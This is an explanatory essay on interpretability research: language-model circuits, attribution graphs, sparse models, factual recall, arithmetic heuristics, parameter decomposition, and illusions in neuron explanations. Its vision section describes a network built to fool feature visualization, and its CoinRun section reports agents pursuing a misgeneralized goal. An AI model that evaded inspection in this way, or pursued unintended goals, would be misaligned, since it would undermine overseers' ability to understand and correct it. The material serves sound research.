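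The S stands for the subject of the sentence, John. Two other types of attention head complete the circuit. Negative name movers lower the probability of the name they attend to, perhaps to limit the penalty when the model is wrong. Backup name movers take over when researchers remove the usual name movers.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, which changes a head's output only along its direct connections to chosen later parts. They made a second version of each sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. They then replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on the altered sentence. Only a few heads in the last layers made much difference, and these included the name movers. The researchers next looked for heads that affect where the name movers attend, found the S-inhibition heads, and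 continued in the same way back to the start.

The researchers also tested whether the heads' labels matched what the heads did. On average, name movers gave 59% of their attention to the right name. The researchers calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. More than 95% of the time, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

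The duplicate-token and induction heads pass on a name's position rather than the name itself. Changing the position they recorded had at least 88% as much effect as patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% as much. The induction heads therefore act as pointers in this circuit instead of predicting the next token, so the usual description of a part can omit its role in other circuits.

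### What 87% means

To measure how well the circuit works by itself, Wang and colleagues compared the logits of the two names. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and a difference of d makes one token eᵈ times as likely as the other. In the full model, the average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". With the heads outside the circuit fixed at their average outputs, the difference was 87% as large, or about 3.1, which makes "Mary" about 22 times as likely.

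The researchers took the averages from sentences with the same grammar and different names, so the other heads still supplied everything that such sentences have in common. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, but not how it recognises that a name should come next. The researchers also left the blocks of units in place, and the model can't do the task without those after the first layer.

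A good match with the full model doesn't prove that a circuit is right. A simpler circuit without the negative and backup name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the complete circuit missed it by 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore added a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the two should still perform about equally well. They did when the researchers removed heads at random or one type at a time. But a search for the worst cases found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's original logit difference. By this measure, the complete circuit was no better than the simpler one.

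The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model rules out repeated names, an extra mention of Mary should cause more errors. With an added sentence about Mary, the model rated "John" as the likelier name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

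Later work points to other limits. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task at about 80%, although Wang and colleagues found that it preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The figures may differ because a comparison of two names doesn't count the times when the model chooses some third word. Whole heads may also be too large to serve as parts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues argue in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) that such large components have many unrelated roles across different kinds of text. If so, what a head does in sentences built from fifteen templates is only one of its many roles. The model may also use different heads for the same task when the wording changes.

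### Tracing one answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues use much smaller parts. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a learned dictionary that replaces all of a model's blocks of units. If x(ℓ) is a token's list of numbers at layer ℓ, the entries' activations a(ℓ) and the estimated output ŷ(ℓ) of that layer's block are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ)x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)a(1) + D(2→ℓ)a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ)

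JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The E's and D's are tables of learned weights. An entry reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of every later block, so one entry can replace a chain of similar ones.

The substitute reproduces the original model's behavior only imperfectly. In an 18-layer test model, the largest version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because the team used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, the transcoder had 30 million entries and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

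To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the substitute. They add back whatever the transcoder missed, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and copy the original model's attention patterns. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because of these corrections. With attention fixed, the input to each entry t is a sum, to which an earlier entry s contributes its activation times a weight, aₛwₛₜ. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. There can be millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the most influential, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

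Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It could have memorised this answer or first worked out that the state is Texas. In the graph, entries for Dallas activate entries for Texas, which combine with entries for capitals to favour "Austin". They also found a shortcut that works alongside these two steps.

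They then tested this account on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas entries weakened the Texas entries, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the entries that favour naming a capital led to answers that weren't capitals. Finally, they suppressed the Texas entries and activated entries for California they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the most convincing test, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce the capital of California.

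Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples all come from these successes. Even in those cases, they say they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. People also have to label the entries and group them by hand. More systematic checks gave mixed results. Across pairs of entries, the graph's predicted influence correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier entry. But when Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the corrected substitute and the original model in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later and then became less similar in later layers.

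Copying the attention patterns leaves out why heads attend where they do. In the sentence about Mary and John, that would omit most of the explanation, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Researchers from five organisations have collaborated on replications and extensions.

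Like LIME, an attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, so it doesn't show what an entry does on other prompts. To find out, Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the weights between entries directly, without choosing a prompt, but interference between unrelated entries made the weights harder to interpret. When they kept only entries that were active on two-digit addition problems, most of the connections made sense. For example, some entries detect a particular number, and others detect that the last digits are 6 and 9 and make answers ending in 5 more likely. Almost none represent the complete answer until the last few layers.

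### Readable units that a network can do without

Ablation can show that a trained network relies on a part, but a network trained differently might do the same task without any part of that kind. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos tested this for class-selective units, which respond mainly to one category, such as Labradors. Facebook AI (2020), the laboratory behind the work, describes how they added selectivity to the quantity that training minimises. In simplified form,

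total loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A positive α encourages class-selective units and a negative α discourages them.

Networks with less selective units were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and sometimes more so. Encouraging selectivity made networks considerably worse. Lower selectivity also helped networks handle blurred and noisy images, but made them easier to fool with deliberately altered ones. Ordinary training seems to produce about as much selectivity as a network can have without losing accuracy, and the researchers don't know why it produces any.

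Facebook AI concludes that people shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons if networks can recognise cats without them. This is a fair warning about class-selective units, but not about readable units in general. If a particular network does use a cat unit, understanding that network requires studying the unit, even if another network could recognise cats without one.

In the experiment, the selectivity of the units changed while the photographs and labels stayed the same, so the training data alone doesn't determine whether a network develops this kind of readable unit.

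### Transformers with few connections

In ordinary networks, even a circuit for a simple task can be large. Andrade (2025) pruned AlexNet to find the circuits for individual categories and kept about 91% of the full network's accuracy, but the average circuit included roughly half of the network. To get smaller circuits, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models at OpenAI with very few connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the others to zero, gradually tightening the limit. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Because each unit has few connections, the model is less able to spread a concept over many units.

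The researchers tested the models on 20 small tasks in the programming language Python. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task when every other part was fixed at its average value. This set, the circuit, had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted Python code equally well. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

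One circuit, with only 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string ends with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first unit's output to locate the opening mark, then copies the second unit's output to the end of the string. A positive value there makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value a single one.

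Another circuit detects whether a list in the code is inside another list, in which case two closing brackets are needed. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two in 80 tokens give only 0.025. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

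All of these models learned from Python code, so the sparse models' circuits are so much smaller because of the constraint on the weights, not differences in training data. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models had a clear explanation, far more than in dense models. That study included a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, so the effect probably isn't specific to code.

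The hypothesis that readable parts require diverse data applies to each level of abstraction separately. Python code and simple stories are narrow compared with the text that most language models learn from, but this doesn't necessarily count against the hypothesis. The readable circuits found so far deal with things like brackets and quotation marks, which appear in a wide variety of contexts in a large collection of code. Testing the hypothesis would require training sparse models on code in which brackets and quotation marks vary much less.

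The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues haven't managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. The three circuits they worked out by hand were ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. Some of the parts also respond to things outside the task, and in harder tasks many concepts are still spread over several parts. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without examples of the task.

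Dense models may contain much the same features as sparse ones, in a less readable form. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations at every layer. They found a channel in a sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to end the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make it end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. If this result holds more widely, training data could have a large influence on which features a network learns, while the constraints on its weights determine whether anyone can find those features by examining one part at a time.

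## Parts that have resisted explanation

Researchers usually publish the circuits they managed to explain, so good records of failure are rare. The most thorough one comes from a team at Google DeepMind, which tried in 2023 to find out how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls facts. For example, the model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball".

### Which sport an athlete plays

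The team studied 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Using ablation, they narrowed the search to five blocks of units in layers 2 to 6, about 50,000 units in all. These blocks take as input a list of numbers for the first name plus a list for the surname, and a simple readout of their output gives the sport. This stripped-down model gave the right sport for 86% of the names in a filtered set.

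The blocks can't work by adding up evidence from each name. If their output f were linear, it would have to satisfy

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

so a model that knew both real basketball players would also credit at least one of the invented ones with basketball. A unit can avoid this by firing only when both names are present. If m is 1 for the first name Michael and j is 1 for the surname Jordan, ReLU(m + j − 1) is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith.

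The simplest hypothesis was that many units work independently, each recognising certain full names and supplying all the model's information about those people. It failed three tests. In one, cutting the connections between blocks clearly harmed performance, which shouldn't happen if the units work independently. In another, the same units should have mattered for every fact about a person, but across nine facts about Michael Jordan, a unit's importance for one fact was almost unrelated to its importance for another.

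The remaining test measured how far a unit responds to the combination of names rather than to each name separately:

excess = E(both names) − E(first name only) − E(surname only) + E(neither)

where E is the unit's average activation. The excess is 0 for a unit that just adds up the names and 1 for the ReLU example above. Among units that directly affect the answer, the typical unit produced only about 23% of its excess itself. Earlier units had already done most of the combining.

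The team also considered a two-stage process, in which early blocks scramble each full name into a distinct pattern and later blocks look that pattern up. If the early blocks only scrambled names, a probe shouldn't be able to read the sport from their output, but the probe's accuracy improved fairly smoothly from block to block. The blocks do scramble names to some extent, since most of their outputs went 60–70% of the way to completely breaking the linear equation. Perhaps they scramble names and look them up at the same time. The team found this version very hard to refute, so it is also hard to learn much from it.

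One readable unit is more active for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete 89% of the time, and removing it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the unit also fires on the word "External" in "External links", and it partly amplifies a baseball signal that earlier units produced, so understanding it doesn't explain how the model identifies baseball players.

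### Facts with no rule behind them

Google DeepMind's team came to think there may be nothing more to find. When a task is pure memorisation, no general property of the input helps with the answer, so intermediate steps that represent such properties don't help the network. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help with working out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. The blocks in Pythia do preserve some general properties, such as "the first name is George", but these don't determine the sport.

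Everything else in the blocks would then be an arbitrary mixture of individual cases. A unit might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, and so on. A table of these outputs would completely describe the unit on this task but would not explain it.

The argument doesn't exclude every readable solution. A network could use one unit per athlete, and each unit would be easy to understand, but a network that stores far more facts than it has units can't do this. Few real tasks require only memorisation. To form English plurals, a network can learn to add "s" and memorise exceptions like "children". People might understand the parts that apply the rule but not those that store the exceptions.

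This limits how far the diversity hypothesis applies. A collection of text that mentions more athletes is more diverse, but the network has to memorise each new athlete separately and gets no closer to a rule. Varied text is full of such facts. A defender can reply that the hypothesis only concerns features useful for the task, and that the result of the lookup, "plays baseball", is readable. Even so, the units that perform the lookup could remain unreadable however varied the text is.

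Two papers from 2026 suggest that the general method of storing facts may be easier to understand than the stored facts. In one, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, researchers trained transformers on artificial facts and let them adjust the embeddings of the subjects. They then froze the block of units, replaced all the facts with new random ones, and set the embeddings to encode these. Without retraining, the frozen block achieved substantial accuracy on the new facts. It had learned to select whichever attribute was requested, while the embeddings held the facts. This can't fully explain how a model recalls facts about Michael Jordan, because many other people share his first name or surname, so neither token's embedding can hold facts about him alone.

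*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that blocks of units in language models store facts at the best rate that information theory allows, which earlier accounts fail to explain. The paper gives a formula for building such a block directly from a list of facts. Blocks built this way need 15 to 63 times fewer parameters than earlier constructions, and replacing one block with another changes the facts a transformer recalls. The formula explains the method, but describing any particular block still requires listing its facts. The formula alone does not show whether training arrives at the same method.

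### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Arithmetic follows general rules, but *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found no sign that four language models had learned a general method like the column addition that children learn at school. On prompts like "226 − 68 =", a few attention heads in Llama 3 8B carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, where units in the second half of the network produce the answer. Fixing everything outside this circuit at its average preserved 96% of the difference in the right answer's score between the full model and one with every part fixed at its average. Good performance required only about 200 units, or 1.5%, in each of these later layers.

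Most of these units are easy to describe. One fires when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to a particular remainder, a pattern of digits, or two equal inputs. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one rule of this kind. It was fairly lenient, because it accepted a match when just over 60% of the relevant prompts agreed.

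These units produce the answer only in combination. Suppose one unit raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of results that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first leaves 31 candidates, the second reduces them to 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158. In the real model, hundreds of such units each raise the score of the right answer slightly. Someone who studied one of them could describe it correctly and still know almost nothing about how the model subtracts.

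The units are much like what the diversity hypothesis would predict, since the model was trained on many different sums and its features are general properties of numbers. But being able to read the units hasn't led to a short explanation of the whole mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of mechanism early in training, so it doesn't seem to have replaced a neater method later on.

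Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama 3 models each use many of the same arithmetic heuristic neurons for problems written in symbols, words and Python code. Sometimes a model solved a problem in one format but not in another. Copying the activations of at most about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

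The researchers conclude that most failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from using a different one. That may be right, but the copied activations came from a run on the same numbers, so they could have carried the right answer with them. The result mainly confirms that these units write the answer. The units' labels were also less stable than the units themselves. On average, only 31% of the shared units in Llama 3 8B had exactly the same labels in all three formats. The figure was 54% for addition and 20% for multiplication.

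### Heads that cover for a missing one

Ablation can make an important part look useless. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers from the circuit that chooses between Mary and John, GPT-2 small's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because the backup name movers took over. Studying a name mover by itself would not reveal that it has backups.

If an attention head directly adds 2 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.5, the rest of the network has compensated for 75% of the head's direct contribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this kind of compensation on ordinary text in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes it more than made up for the missing head.

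Some of this compensation happens without a backup. Before a transformer produces its output, it rescales the numbers representing each token to a standard overall size. If removing a head makes these numbers smaller overall, the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda found that this alone could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect. They traced another part of the compensation to small groups of units that normally cancel some of the head's output and cancel less when the head is removed.

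McGrath and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that later layers compensate for a missing attention layer even in models trained without dropout. Dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing parts, therefore can't be the only cause of such backups. It is still unclear why ordinary training produces them.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder is partly predictable, which suggests it isn't just random noise that researchers can safely ignore. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) reports that a linear formula applied to the original activations predicted about half of the error itself and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders also had large errors on mostly the same passages as smaller ones.

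An error can be predictable without being understood. An autoencoder that made every activation 10% too small would leave an error of exactly a tenth of each activation, which is predictable but contains no new features. The unpredictable half may be harder to explain. Engels and colleagues found fewer signs in it of features that a larger dictionary might pick up, and autoencoders that they trained on it performed worse. It also caused a proportional share of the model's loss in performance when they replaced the original activations with the autoencoder's imperfect copy. Larger dictionaries alone may therefore not be enough to account for the error.

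Other dictionary entries are hard to explain because they are active on a large share of all tokens. Listing the passages that activate an entry helps little if almost any passage does. Researchers suspected that these entries were by-products of how autoencoders learn. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) by deleting the directions that these entries occupy and training new autoencoders on what was left. Far fewer such entries appeared, so the original ones seem to reflect something in the language model.

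Many of these entries come in pairs that point in opposite directions, and each pair represents one quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues linked some of the entries to a token's position, its part of speech, or how certain the model is about the next token. To understand such an entry, a researcher has to ask what makes its value rise and fall, rather than when it is active.

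### Splitting the weights

Perhaps these are all the wrong parts. Units and heads come from the architecture, and autoencoder entries describe a network's activity, which is the result of its computation. Parameter decomposition instead splits up the weights that do the computing. Lee Sharkey, one of its developers, described its aims in an interview with Filan, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*: the pieces should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few as possible for any one input, and each piece should be simple. If the pieces didn't have to be simple, the whole network could count as one piece.

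The method of Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, is called VPD. It writes each table of weights W as a sum:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes an input x, calculates the number v·x, and outputs the direction u multiplied by that number. A second network estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how necessary each piece is for each token. During training, the method turns the unnecessary pieces down by varying amounts, searches for the combination that does the most harm, and adjusts the pieces to reduce that harm.

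This search prevents decompositions that reproduce the model's outputs without explaining them. For example, the method could invent a separate piece for every training sentence, each designed to reproduce the model's output on that sentence alone. This decomposition would work perfectly if each piece were tested only with all the others switched off, but the output would be wrong with some of the others partly on. The search also deals with parts that cancel each other out, as in some cases of compensation. If removing either of two pieces alone makes a difference but removing both does not, VPD should count both as necessary.

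Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 were necessary for a given token. In further runs, they increased the number of available pieces eightfold, but the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all their extra entries. In an automated test, the pieces were about as coherent as transcoder entries.

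Most pieces in the attention layers span several heads. Two pieces in one layer are necessary for 97% and almost 100% of tokens. One acts on the attending token, and the other on the tokens it can attend to. Their interaction is strongest at short distances, which suggests that together they make several heads attend to recent tokens. Neither a list of examples for one piece nor a study of one head would have shown this. But the method would still struggle to separate many circuits that are all in use at every position, as a commenter pointed out in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

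The pieces also leave out a lot. With all of them switched on, the model performed as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the necessary pieces switched on, it performed as well as the original had after 8% to 12%. The equivalent figure for GPT-4 with an autoencoder in one layer was similar, at 10%. VPD replaced weights in every layer, but in a far smaller model.

A longer search also found combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces that wrecked the model's predictions. The divergence from the original predictions, which would be 0 if nothing changed, rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, because an extensive search can exploit tiny amounts of interference that never matter in practice. They also don't know how much resistance is enough.

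In a May 2026 post, released as audio by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the developers of VPD described it as more or less ready for models that people care about. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) had much less success with it on larger models. They used VPD to split one weight matrix in each of three models into pieces, then gave a language model four examples that activate one piece and one example that belongs to another. The table shows how often the language model found the odd one out, compared with 20% for guessing.

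| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Their own method trains a dictionary of activations alongside the pieces of weights, and each dictionary entry switches one piece on or off. The pieces have to reproduce the output of the weight matrix they came from, whereas VPD evaluates its pieces by the model's final output. In Qwen 3 8B, removing the pieces tied to a chosen feature had 6.7 times as much effect on that feature, relative to other features, as removing random pieces. For VPD the figure was 0.9, no better than chance.

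The developers of a rival method made these comparisons, using one table per model. Cao and colleagues also left out VPD's search for harmful combinations, because it had mixed or negative effects on their results. Their pieces are therefore easier to read, but haven't passed the test meant to expose invented ones. Some of the pieces do agree with earlier work. In a separate decomposition of all 72 tables in GPT-2 small, one pair of pieces in a known induction head responded to names and to the tokens that follow names, and removing the pair suppressed the head's usual attention pattern.

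### Groups of neurons

Researchers can also keep the original units and study them in groups. Filan divided networks into groups of neurons with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. Trained networks usually split into such groups more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than copies with their weights shuffled, so the arrangement of the weights matters as well as their sizes.

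He then tested whether each group was important, meaning that removing it harmed the network more than removing random neurons from the same layer, and coherent, meaning that its neurons responded to similar features of the input. Many groups passed these tests, but not all did. In an image classifier, grouping neurons by their activity gave unusually coherent groups more often than chance would. Strong connections therefore help identify which neurons belong together, but they do not guarantee that a person can understand what those neurons do.

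### Telling the explanations apart

A part of a neural network can be hard to explain because it is the wrong unit to study, because the computation is spread over many parts, or because the computation has no short description. The remedy depends on which of these is true.

If explanation failed because the network was divided into the wrong parts, another division should produce parts with short descriptions that predict the effects of new edits. Those descriptions should still hold when other parts are removed in unexpected combinations. The pair of attention pieces in VPD looks like a case of this, since the behaviour was hard to see in any single head. Readable examples alone would be weak evidence, because autoencoders trained on random networks produce them too.

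Arithmetic looks more like computation that is spread across many parts. Most of these parts already have reasonable labels, and a full explanation would just be long. If so, a program that combined all the labelled rules should predict the model's answers, including its mistakes, and do so better than rival explanations. Its predictions should also improve steadily as researchers add rules. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) describes a way to compare rival explanations. Before looking inside the model, the researchers wrote down several candidate rules, including the correct one. They then measured how well each rule predicted the model's answers and its behaviour under interventions.

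The crucial question about stored facts is whether there is a short description of how a network retrieves them, and failed searches can't answer it. Researchers could get better evidence by training two copies of a network on the same thousands of invented names, with sports assigned at random for one copy and by a hidden rule about the names for the other. If readable intermediate steps appeared only in the copy trained with the rule, that would suggest that the other copy lacks them because its facts have no pattern. If neither copy had readable steps, the more likely cause would be the tools or the choice of parts to study. Because both copies would be trained on the same names, a difference between them would also show that varied inputs aren't enough to make parts readable.

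## Whether an explanation survives a change of inputs

Representative data may influence which parts a network develops during training, and it also influences what researchers see when they study those parts. Suppose a network has learned to read postcodes from a whole country's mail, but a researcher studies one of its units using only envelopes from a single clerk, who crosses his sevens and no other digit. If the unit detects short horizontal strokes in any digit, it will look like a detector for sevens because the researcher tested it on narrow data, even though the network learned from varied data.

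### One neuron, three meanings

This happened with the language model BERT. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through the model from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering data set, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT's last layer summarises each sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each position in the list as a neuron. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences from each collection that gave it the highest values.

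On Quora, the sentences that activate neuron 221 most strongly are questions about what a song means. In the question-answering passages, they begin with a date and report an event, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium. In the novels, they describe someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear explanation of the neuron, but the explanation would have depended on which collection it was.

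Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, and in 14% of the sets drawn at random. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, so individual neurons were no more meaningful than these mixtures. The average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of sentences.

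Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of activation space. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along a direction can therefore share one pattern in one collection and a different pattern in another, even though the direction represents neither. The annotators' imagination also contributed. One annotator reported 40 patterns across 25 directions, and another reported 23 across 40.

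Some directions did keep their meaning. The team sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. This should happen by chance for 2/5!, or 1.7%, of pairs of neurons and words. It happened for 23–30% of pairs within a single collection of sentences, but for only 1.9% in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce (less than one in ten million), but most of the patterns in any one collection didn't carry over to the others.

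These neurons are hard to study with local analysis because they are positions in a summary of a whole sentence. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one particular next token should behave more consistently. It also takes examples from at least two sources for each neuron it studies. This is a sensible but weak precaution, since neuron 221 seemed to change its meaning with every new source.

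Explanations based on sparse autoencoders can also fail when the inputs change. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for dictionary entries in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered. Entries that worked on one data set worked inconsistently on others. Linear probes did better than the entries on the data the probes were fitted to, but their performance on other data also varied widely.

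### Images that no camera took

Synthetic images don't solve this problem for vision models. Making them doesn't require a collection of photographs, but they are themselves very unusual inputs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed how far a unit's response to these images can differ from its response to photographs.

They first built a network designed to mislead. Let F be a unit that responds to feathers and D one that responds to doughnuts. A small added classifier, E, outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant k, the new unit computes

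A = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)) + ReLU(D − kE)

For a photograph, the second term is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, the first term is zero and A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, while its synthetic image shows a doughnut. Making this change to every unit in InceptionV1's last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a trick, so the team also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. Each unit in the last layer stands for a known category, such as cats. If a synthetic cat image shows how the network recognises cats, it should excite much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activity it produced resembled that from cat photographs about as little as the activity from photographs of other categories did. The resemblance increased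 only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a synthetic image needn't have the textures of a photograph. A difference in the middle layers is more worrying because researchers think those layers detect parts of objects. However, the test covered only images made for the last layer, so it doesn't show that images made for an early curve detector are equally misleading.

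The paper also proves a limit on how well anyone can predict a unit's responses from such images. Suppose a unit's output ranges from 0 to 1, and a researcher knows one input that produces 0 and one that produces 1. For any other input, the safest prediction is ½, which can be wrong by as much as ½. Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network doesn't reduce this maximum error, because many networks share the same two extremes and differ everywhere else. The proof concerns the worst case, and trained units may be easier to predict. But people also struggled to predict responses to less extreme photographs in the two-image tests.

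Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore what a unit might do, and other methods to confirm it. The evidence for curve detectors already meets this standard, since it includes rotated photographs, hand-sorted images and the network's weights as well as synthetic images.

### The coin that moved

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go right" lead to the same place in every training level, however many there are. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels and then moved the coin to random places (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The network that Hilton and colleagues had studied and published did the same.

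The agents still collected many coins by running into them, so their scores alone could have hidden the problem. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that only moved right, with or without a jump or a drop, got it in 55.50%. The small difference may just reflect the agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

Hilton and colleagues had found a direction in their network that responded to coins and raised the value function's estimate of future reward. When Langosco's team applied the same tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer raised the value estimate. Several directions had coins among their strongest examples, but together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. Someone who read only the first analysis could easily have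 concluded that the agent was looking for coins.

Jacob Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he had doubts about the new feature analysis. His network had trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the modified levels came from a later version without the squares that show the character's speed. The coin's position was therefore not the only change. The team had also used the modified levels to choose the directions and to measure their effects. The old coin direction might still have had an effect, but one too small for it to be selected. He suggested choosing directions on the ordinary levels and measuring their effects on the modified ones.

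If the coin direction did matter less, Hilton wanted to know why. Earlier layers might detect the moved coin less strongly, which would mean the description of what activates the direction had failed, or later layers might use the signal less, which would mean the description of its role had failed. He also warned that the examples that activate a direction most strongly can exaggerate a minor part of what it responds to. In his study, all the examples for the "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" direction contained buzzsaws, although the direction often responds to platforms without any.

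The published paper includes a test that doesn't depend on choosing directions. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made it possible for the agent to pass through the wall at the end. It did so all 114 times it got there, although the value estimate was highest just before the wall. Apparently, the policy had learned to go right, while the value function had learned to give high values to positions next to the wall.

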